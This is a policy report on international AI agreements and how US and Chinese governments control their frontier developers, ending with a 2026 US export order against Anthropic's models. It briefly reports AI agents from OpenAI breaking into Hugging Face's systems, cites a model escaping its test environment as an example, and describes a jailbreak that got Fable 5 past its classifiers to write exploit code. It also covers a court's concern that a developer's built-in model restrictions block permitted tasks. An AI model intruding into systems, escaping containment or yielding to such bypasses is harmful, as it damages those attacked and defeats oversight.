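# International agreements on AI development when governments control their own developers

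## What states might agree on, and how a government controls an AI developer

In international agreements on AI development, states accept common rules for building, testing and releasing the most capable AI systems. Most existing agreements are declarations without legal force. Stricter ones, which would limit how powerful a system anyone may build, are still drafts. Meanwhile, governments have been gaining power over the companies that would have to follow the rules. That power could help an agreement by enabling a government to keep its promises, but it could also hinder one, because a government that controls its own AI industry has more reason to act alone.

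A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today's are very large neural networks, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, images and computer code. A training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. What the network learns is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier developer is a company or institute that builds such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American ones, and DeepSeek is the best known in China. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that the industry is overwhelmingly in these two countries.

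A treaty binds the states that join it, but it binds companies only through implementing legislation, the national law a state uses to make its companies comply. A government's promise about frontier models is therefore roughly as reliable as its control over its developers, and how much control it needs depends on what it has promised.

### From shared principles to a joint project

The least demanding agreement states shared principles, such as that AI should be safe, transparent and under human control. A government can sign it without having any power over a developer, because it doesn't require anyone to change what they do.

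Incident notices are a slightly bigger commitment. States would set up an incident channel, through which one government tells another about a dangerous AI event, such as a model that has escaped from its test environment and broken into other people's computers. The United States and China have begun a dialogue that is to include such a channel. A government can pass on only what it knows, and the company usually knows first, so the channel works no better than the domestic rules that require companies to report incidents to their government.

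States could also agree on common tests. Their testers would look for the same dangerous abilities using the same methods, and each country would accept the others' results. A government would need access to the model, preferably before release, and someone with the authority to act on a bad result.

Limits on training would require much more of governments. Such limits usually rely on a compute threshold, which is a limit or trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above the threshold, a developer would need permission or would have to stop. A government must be able to forbid its own company from doing something the company badly wants to do, and rival governments must be able to confirm this through verification, the ways in which parties check that others keep an agreement. Both leading powers have objections. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept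 checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. On this account, the United States can substitute national control for an international agreement, which is important for what follows.

Finally, in a joint project, several governments would pool their money, chips and staff to build frontier models together. France, Germany and the European Commission planned such a project for early 2026, the non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative. CFG, a Brussels think tank, welcomed it as the best funded of its kind in the world. Europe had little lead to give away, but an American or Chinese government that joined such a project would be sharing a lead it now closely guards.

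Proposals for Washington and Beijing tend to fall in the middle of this range. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay on state power over AI companies, recommends talks on tests for dangerous capabilities, advance notice of high-risk releases, protection of model weights, incident reports and crisis communication, along with a few red lines on matters such as biological weapons. Its author expects the race for capability to continue largely unaffected by whatever the talks produce.

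### The means of national control

National control here means any power of a government to decide what a developer on its territory may build, release or sell, whether or not the government owns shares in the developer. The mildest form is a duty to report. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, requiring developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters with the government. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, which suggests that controls of this kind may not last when the presidency changes hands.

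A further step is to give state testers early access to models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary arrangements with the main American developers. An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day window in which a developer may let the government examine a model before release. The order does not set up a licensing regime, but several AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect early access and continuous consultation around major launches. The Cairo Review essay compares the result to an informal review.

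A government can also use its purchasing power as a large customer to pressure a developer. In early 2026, the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic, which was willing to support lawful national-security work except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply to every buyer, while the department held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful uses.

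Export controls require permission before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreigners, sometimes including foreigners inside the country. They have a large effect on a product that people all over the world use through the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with such controls.

Licensing power is the legal authority to forbid an activity unless the government has permitted it. A developer that could previously proceed unless the government stopped it must instead wait for approval. China comes closer to licensing than the United States does, through its filing and registration requirements for models.

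The remaining means of control, golden shares and equity stakes, work from inside the company. A golden share is a share or contract right that lets a government veto certain company decisions, however little of the company it owns. The US government obtained one in the steelmaker US Steel in 2025, when it approved the firm's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. An equity stake is an ordinary holding of shares by a government or a public fund, with or without voting rights. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes options ranging from small non-voting stakes, or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), to a fund that pays dividends to every citizen. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and India may take a small share in the developer Sarvam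 AI in return for public support.

The most extreme form of control is seizure, in which the state takes over the company. A takeover in the United States would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that courts could not settle quickly. The legal obstacles are lower in China, but a seized laboratory might lose the engineers who made it valuable.

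The Cairo Review essay arranges much of this as a staged escalation for the United States. It begins with visibility: reports, model evaluations, disclosure of computing clusters, security requirements. Conditional permission follows, when the state has a say over access to the largest training runs, over certain releases, over who may use a model and over whether its weights may circulate. Then comes operational integration, with secret development work, secure facilities, dependence on defence contracts and government priority in the allocation of chips and power. Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. Four things could speed the process up:

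- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold;
- a training run or jump in capability that officials learn about too late;
- military dependence on frontier models;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

In 2026 the stages overlapped. American developers were still reporting to the government voluntarily, as in the first stage, when the export restriction, a second-stage measure, took two models off the market. By then Anthropic engineers were also working inside the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, which belongs to the integration stage. The stages are better understood as layers of control that a government can add in any order.

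The essay is more persuasive when it separates ownership from authority over release. The US government owned no part of Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5. The Chinese state steers its developers through computing power, procurement, data rules and administrative guidance, mostly without owning them. A state can also own a stake without gaining control. Kalash wants any public stake to sit in a ring-fenced fund, with capped or suspended votes and no power to direct what models produce, because a state that profits from a company may regulate it less strictly. A government that followed this advice would collect dividends but gain no new power to stop a training run, so a 5 per cent stake without votes would be less useful for a treaty than a modest licensing law.

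In the Fable 5 case, the government improvised its authority, and there was no settled rule about who decides. Intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department and the White House all played a part, as did Amazon's cloud business, which public reports credit with alerting officials to a way around the model's safeguards. Governments also mostly lack the computing power and staff to evaluate frontier models independently, according to Chatham House, so they depend on what developers tell them or agree to show them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major developers spend in a week.

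### What states have agreed so far

Since 2023 states have produced many texts about advanced AI but very little law. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain hosted the first of a series of summits, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a nonbinding declaration acknowledging that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the main commitments came from companies. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made nonbinding promises to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not contain.

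At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China, France, Germany and India, endorsed a text calling for AI to be open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, but the United States and Britain did not, according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), emphasized the public interest and digital divides. By the time of the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which was also non-binding, the word "safety" was no longer in the summits' name, a columnist complained in Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*. The columnist also dismissed the declaration as language that dozens of countries could sign without changing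 anything.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the only treaty in this history, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention requires states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use. It does not cover national defence, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and sets no limit on what a developer may build.

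The United Nations has added two standing bodies: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a seat, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to supply it with evidence. Secretary-General António Guterres presented them in September 2025 in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. It was the first discussion of AI that 111 of the countries there had joined, according to Guterres in UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Neither body can impose anything on a state or a company.

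On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks for mandatory tests before release and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross defined capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 leaders backed the call at launch, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. At the General Assembly the next day, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would not accept (quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Two months after the launch, 32 states and the European Commission had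 signed.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists its signers as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, but his government did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

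The commitments are fairly concrete for a voluntary text. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers committed to publish the capabilities and known risks of their models, admit qualified independent evaluators and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments committed to open safe channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Together, the signers are to develop a common evaluation framework, focusing especially on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, biological and chemical risks. They are also to put the non-sensitive results in a public repository.

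This arrangement depends mostly on the companies. The US government has the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and it promised nothing. The governments that signed can order very little from those three firms. They have more say over their own, smaller developers. Canada had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reported, so the investor and the company are on the same list. President Macron has since suggested another way for countries without a frontier developer to exert influence. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he told a UN summit in a message two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders were behind the Paris Call, and argued that acceptance of its principles should be a condition of access to markets.

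That summit met in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres asked states there to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He had in mind common safety measures, coordinated tests, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation and is meant to help countries build their own safety institutions, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no sign that Washington or Beijing would take part. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a small country that only buys AI to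 have something more tangible, a right written into the purchase to switch the product off.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that better summits and clearer principles cannot fix misaligned interests. The United States and China put national advantage first, middle powers want access to the technology more than they want rules for it, international bodies cannot enforce anything, and allies as well as rivals disagree about basic facts. In their view, rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, which in practice means after a disaster, such as a financial collapse set off by AI, a misuse of autonomous weapons, or a system that slips out of control. Such an event would shorten the time for decisions and weaken those who now block them.

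The paper bases its argument on past crises. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities. The paper treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. It concludes that crises produce durable rules where institutions, experts and monitoring already exist and can be used immediately. It therefore recommends that governments prepare with draft treaties that states could adopt quickly, red lines agreed in advance, safety institutes with a formal mandate for emergencies, tested shutdown procedures, and back-channels between rival governments.

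Three successes and a failure are weak evidence for a general rule, and the authors concede that crises do not reliably produce good governance. Chernobyl led to a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which did not limit reactors. Basel III is a set of common standards that each country writes into its own law. WannaCry mainly led to larger national agencies. On this evidence, a crisis might well lead states to adopt incident notices and common tests for AI, but limits on training would remain harder to agree on.

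The theory has already had a small test. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that the UN's scientific panel concluded in September that the traditional approach to safety was failing. The Finnish–Norwegian call came out the same day and the Paris Call seven weeks later. Both are non-binding, and the US and Chinese governments signed neither at launch. Perhaps the incident was too small to count as the crisis the paper describes.

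A larger incident need not lead to a treaty either. The Cairo Review essay lists a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the conditions for outright nationalisation, and Wilkinson and colleagues hope that much the same kind of shock would lead to international rules. A government could respond by taking charge of its developers, inviting its rivals to negotiate, or doing both at once, and the two responses might conflict.

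## How control at home can help or block an agreement abroad

Ferguson (2026), writing for Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A government that wants to slow the race between states also has to deal with the race among its own companies. Political scientists have studied such simultaneous negotiations at home and abroad for decades, mostly in trade and arms control.

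### Negotiating at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader as a player in a two-level game. The leader negotiates with foreign governments at one table and with domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. A sensible move at one table can do serious damage at the other, and an agreement has to be acceptable at both. A country's win-set is the set of agreements its domestic players would accept. Two governments can agree only on something in both win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

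Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs to work, with or without a vote. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund to cut spending and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Frontier developers have a similar veto wherever their government cannot compel them. Suppose a government promises that nobody on its territory will train a model above a compute threshold, and a developer does so anyway. The government has broken its word without wanting to, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Fear of this, or of voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could have kept, can be enough to prevent a deal.

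Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that when one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Each company may therefore refuse to slow down first, even if it thinks a slowdown is wise. A licensing law changes this calculation, because a developer that waits for permission knows that its domestic competitors are waiting too. Some companies might accept limits under a law that they would never adopt alone. The main argument that control helps is that it enlarges the win-set and makes involuntary defection less likely in this way. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic regulation and then extending it to other countries, although the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, has international coordination coming first.

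A government that controls its AI companies can still face obstacles at home to an international agreement. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government, told Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification takes a two-thirds vote. Putnam also warns against treating the state as a single person, since its senior officials usually disagree about what the national interest requires. For example, a commerce department may want to use a licensing law to stop a training run that the defence department is counting on.

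A large win-set can also weaken a government's bargaining position. Negotiators often say that they would accept a proposal but couldn't get it approved at home, and Putnam shows that a small win-set can bring better terms. A government known to have complete power over its developers can't use this excuse. Its promises are more believable, but the other side can push it to concede more, so it might prefer to keep some of its companies' objections available to cite in negotiations.

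### Terms first, enforcement afterwards

Many theories of international cooperation start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When states play it repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep them from cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of two powers that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because either could retaliate by shooting down the other's. The threat works only if both sides care enough about later rounds, which is called having a long shadow of the future.

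Fearon adds that states must choose a deal before they can enforce one. There are always many ways to write a treaty, and the parties rank them differently. In his model, the parties first bargain over terms, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they keep the deal or break it. A long shadow of the future makes it easier to enforce a deal but harder to reach one, because each side may hold out for better terms if the terms are going to last.

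National control could both help and block an agreement. If Washington and Beijing could each bind their developers for twenty years, neither would worry much about companies cheating. But a limit that preserved the present American lead would then do so for twenty years, which would give China good reason to wait for a better offer. If control were weak, the terms would matter less, but only because nobody would expect them to last.

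In 2026 the United States and China had hardly begun the bargaining phase. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins", and that his adviser David Sacks said China had already rejected a slowdown. Sacks also raised the problem of enforcement, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

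### What a licence is worth to a rival

A small example shows how much national control might matter to the government on the other side of the table. All the numbers are invented. Two countries consider restraining their developers. One of them, the rival, gains 30 if the other country's restraint holds. If it fails, the rival loses 50, because its own developers stood still while the other country's moved ahead. If *p* is the chance that restraint holds, the rival's expected gain is

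30*p* − 50(1 − *p*).

The expected result is positive only if *p* is above 62.5 per cent. If the other government cannot control its companies, and there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them trains a forbidden model (a breakout), its rival can expect to lose 10 and refuses to sign. If a licensing law with inspectors and heavy penalties cuts the chance of a breakout to 10 per cent, the rival can expect to gain 22 and signs.

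The licence, however, does not stop the state from running a secret programme of its own. If the chance of such a programme is *q*, and is independent of what the companies do, restraint holds with probability 0.9(1 − *q*). This drops below 62.5 per cent once *q* exceeds about 30 per cent, and the rival then refuses even though the companies are under firm control.

Wagman (2026) similarly argues, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Since perfect verification is impossible, Wagman's aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to deter it. In the example, early detection would let the rival restart its own work sooner and so reduce the loss of 50. If the loss were 25, the rival would need only about 45 per cent confidence. It would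 then sign even without the licence if it put the chance of a secret state programme below about 9 per cent. Verification can therefore replace some national control. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, compares several methods of verification.

Real governments may see quite different payoffs. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), Chinese policymakers seem to think AI is still far from rapidly improving itself. Restraint may therefore be worth less to them than to the Americans who propose it. If the gain in the example were 10 instead of 30, the rival would need more than 83 per cent confidence. The licence would still be enough, but only if the chance of a secret programme were below about 7 per cent.

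Being cheated may harm the United States less than the example assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States would probably keep its lead. The article concludes that this strengthens the case for American regulation without an agreement with China.

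### When the state shares in the profits

As a government gains power over its developers, its control could make an international agreement harder in four ways. The government may come to depend on the developers' revenue, rely on orders that it can withdraw overnight, or draw the companies into secret work. A rival may also come to regard the companies as arms of the state, whatever they are doing.

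Another invented example shows how tax revenue affects a government's choice. A company earns 100 in extra profit if it races rather than holding back. Racing also creates risks, such as accidents and attacks, which its government counts as a cost of 40. With a 21 per cent tax on profits, the government gains only 21 from racing, so it prefers restraint.

Now the government acquires shares. It still collects its 21 in tax, and it also receives its share of the remaining 79.

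| Government's stake | Tax plus share of profit | Result after a risk cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21 | −19 |
| 5 per cent | about 25 | about −15 |
| 24 per cent | about 40 | about 0 |
| 50 per cent | 60.5 | +20.5 |

Racing becomes worthwhile for the government when its stake, *s*, exceeds about 24 per cent, the point at which 21 + 79*s* = 40. A profits tax above 40 per cent would have the same effect without any public stake. A stake of 5 per cent, the size that OpenAI has reportedly discussed, would change the decision only for a government that valued the risk at between 21 and 25 and so was almost undecided already. If the government valued the risk at more than 100, even full ownership would not make racing worthwhile. Kalash advises limiting the votes of a public stake because of the same conflict of interest.

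The model leaves out most of what governments care about. It omits national income, although wages, exports and cheaper services may be worth far more than the tax on one company's profits. A government that valued those at 20 would prefer racing even if it owned no shares. The model also omits military power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the growing investment in AI by the United States, China and other states to its potential to amplify a state's power. A government that shares this view would give dividends little weight.

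Voters may push a government the other way, towards slowing AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. A fund that paid AI dividends to every citizen might change some of those opinions, and it would then affect the government through elections as well as the budget.

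The profit of 100 is also doubtful, because it should be the difference between what the company earns when everyone races and what it earns when everyone holds back. The blog Continuations argues that a negotiated pause would leave every company better off, because revenue would catch up with the models' abilities while spending on new equipment fell. If so, an owner would want the pause too. A large public stake is most dangerous to an agreement when the company would lose customers by holding back, for instance because foreign competitors had not joined.

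### Orders that a government can withdraw overnight

Two governments may both want a deal and still fail to make one because of the commitment problem: neither can assure the other that it will keep its side later, when cheating has become more attractive. Strong control over developers makes companies less likely to break the agreement, but it doesn't stop the government from changing its own mind. If the government can use that control at its own discretion, it can act on the change immediately.

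American control of frontier models is largely of this kind. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls it a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide whether a model is released to the public, only to approved users or to nobody. Officials can reverse these decisions by issuing a new order. In the example of the licence, suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the next president will suspend the law. Restraint then holds with a probability of only 60 per cent, below the 62.5 per cent the rival requires, so the risk of a reversal by a future president can prevent a deal just as the risk of a secret programme can.

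A leader's freedom to act without the legislature can help an agreement, as Putnam's main case shows. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a budget stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised to try for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. The Germans and the Japanese acted first. For more than six months, they could rely only on the political damage Carter would suffer if he went back on his word. Congress had long blocked the oil measure, so he could deliver only because he had administrative powers that didn't need its approval. He finally used them, but late, with prices due to reach world levels by October 1981.

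Legislation takes longer and gives partners more assurance. It also gives negotiators more leverage. The economist Thomas Schelling observed, in a passage Putnam quotes, that an executive bound by law has a firm position that its negotiating partners can see. But a government also needs to be able to lift a legal limit on its developers in retaliation if the other side cheats. A sensible licensing law might therefore let officials suspend the limit only after a formal finding that another party had broken the agreement.

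### Inspectors and secret work

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because an agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. In their model, a deal can last only if its reward, multiplied by the chance of detecting cheating, exceeds what the cheater expects to gain. More inspection raises that chance, but it may also expose the inspected state's weaknesses, and beyond some point that state does better to refuse. If the inspection needed to catch cheating would expose too much, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would keep it.

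The evidence comes from three arms races that make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would exploit them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. In the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

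AI looks hard to control through an international agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread. States almost never reached a deal on technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, but it has few uses, so states could accept intensive inspections. AI seems to have both problems, because the same frontier model can write business software or search for weaknesses in an enemy's network, and companies in every industry use such models.

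Control can make this worse when it brings secret state work into a company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. If some of the same people and machines also served an intelligence agency, its government would probably keep foreign inspectors out. The rival would then have no good way to lower its estimate of *q*, the chance of a secret programme. In the example, a 15 per cent chance of a secret programme and a 20 per cent chance that a later government lifts the licence would each be tolerable alone, but together they reduce the chance that restraint holds to about 61 per cent.

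A government with firm control could instead keep military and civilian AI work apart. Vaynman and Volpe note that in the 1970s, American and Soviet civilian space-launch centres looked nothing like missile silos, although both used rockets. Separate buildings, computers and staff for military AI would make it easier to admit inspectors to the civilian side. This would be expensive, and the rival government would still have to worry about the military side.

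### How a rival sees the same controls

*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of how states that want only to be safe can become enemies. Measures that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. When the others respond, the first state feels its fears were justified. According to Jervis, the danger is smaller when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones and when being exploited does states little harm.

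Other governments find it hard to tell when a state's control over an AI developer is defensive. A government that can stop a training run can often direct one too, and both require much the same reports, security rules and official access. According to the Cairo Review essay, the biggest danger in the growth of state power over AI companies is that other governments will mistake defensive control for offensive control. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values stand in the way of national security. American analysts often treat China's private laboratories as effectively nationalised, although the essay finds no evidence that these laboratories have been deeply involved in China's military industry.

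Governments have already reacted to one another in this way over ordinary business. *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) describes a new type of security dilemma between China and some of the richer democracies, in which each state draws its own firms further into security and intelligence work and responds to the other's moves by reducing trade and investment. Within three years, the European Commission went from calling Chinese companies' activities a mutual benefit to treating them as a major security liability. In July 2026, MacCarthy reported a similar pattern with AI models. Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would allow American surveillance, and American authorities were moving towards a ban on Chinese models, he reported. This is good evidence of a spiral in trade, but it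 is less clear whether the spiral also prevents agreements on safety, since the same fears led China and the United States to discuss AI.

Tighter control also changes how a rival interprets a breach. A government with weak control over its developers can blame a broken promise on a company, and Putnam notes that a clever negotiator may present a deliberate breach as an involuntary one. Total control removes that excuse, which should discourage cheating. But the rival will then also take a real accident, such as a model trained past the limit by mistake, for a decision by the state, and may retaliate.

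### What the cases should show

A crisis can lead to both national control and international negotiations. When the two grew together, that is little evidence that one caused the other, unless the order of events or the reasons officials gave connect them.

If governments need control over their developers to keep international commitments, agreements that bind companies can be expected to come after national licensing laws or together with them. Where control is weak, breaches can be expected to come from companies acting against their government's wishes. Fearon's argument predicts long disputes over terms even between governments that could enforce a deal.

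If revenue is an obstacle, governments with a larger share of the profits can be expected to resist limits on sales more strongly, with finance or industry ministries leading the resistance. A state that owned much of an industry and still accepted costly limits would be evidence against this. If the obstacle is that governments can change their decisions at will, foreign partners can be expected to ask for laws, long contracts or guarantees instead of assurances, and to look for suppliers of their own after a sudden reversal.

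If secrecy is blocking an agreement, talks are likely to fail more often over inspections than over the limits themselves, and to go better when civilian work has its own sites and staff. If a rival's suspicion is the obstacle, the likely sequence is that one government tightens control of its companies, the other cites this as a threat and tightens control of its own, and the talks then stall. The clearest evidence against this second explanation would be a rival asking for tighter control because it fears the other country's companies more than that country's government.

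## The US order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. By then OpenAI had also held back a model at the government's request. The US government showed that it could stop a release within hours, which a treaty partner would want to know. It did so without consulting its allies, some of whom had helped to test the model.

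### A dispute over too many limits

The government and Anthropic were already in court when the order arrived. Their contract talks had broken down over Anthropic's ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation lets the Pentagon remove a supplier's products from its systems and forbid contractors to use them in Pentagon work.

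The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. In Washington, an appeals panel refused on 8 April to suspend the other, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real grounds to expect sabotage, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's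 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block tasks the contract allowed. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would.

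Seventeen former national security officials supported that request, arguing that no company can keep a promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They were taking Anthropic's side, but the appeals court's reasoning does allow this outcome. Companies have made most of the concrete promises in the international texts so far. An American developer that promised foreign governments to keep its models out of a certain kind of weapon could lose its defence business by keeping that promise.

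### From a voluntary review to an order in ten days

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order that created the 30-day window for government testing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can attack computers (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The window comes before other trusted partners receive the model, and developers may choose those partners together with officials. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pressed for 14. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, so the scheme did not yet exist when Anthropic released its models on 9 June.

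Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past such safeguards. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

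The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

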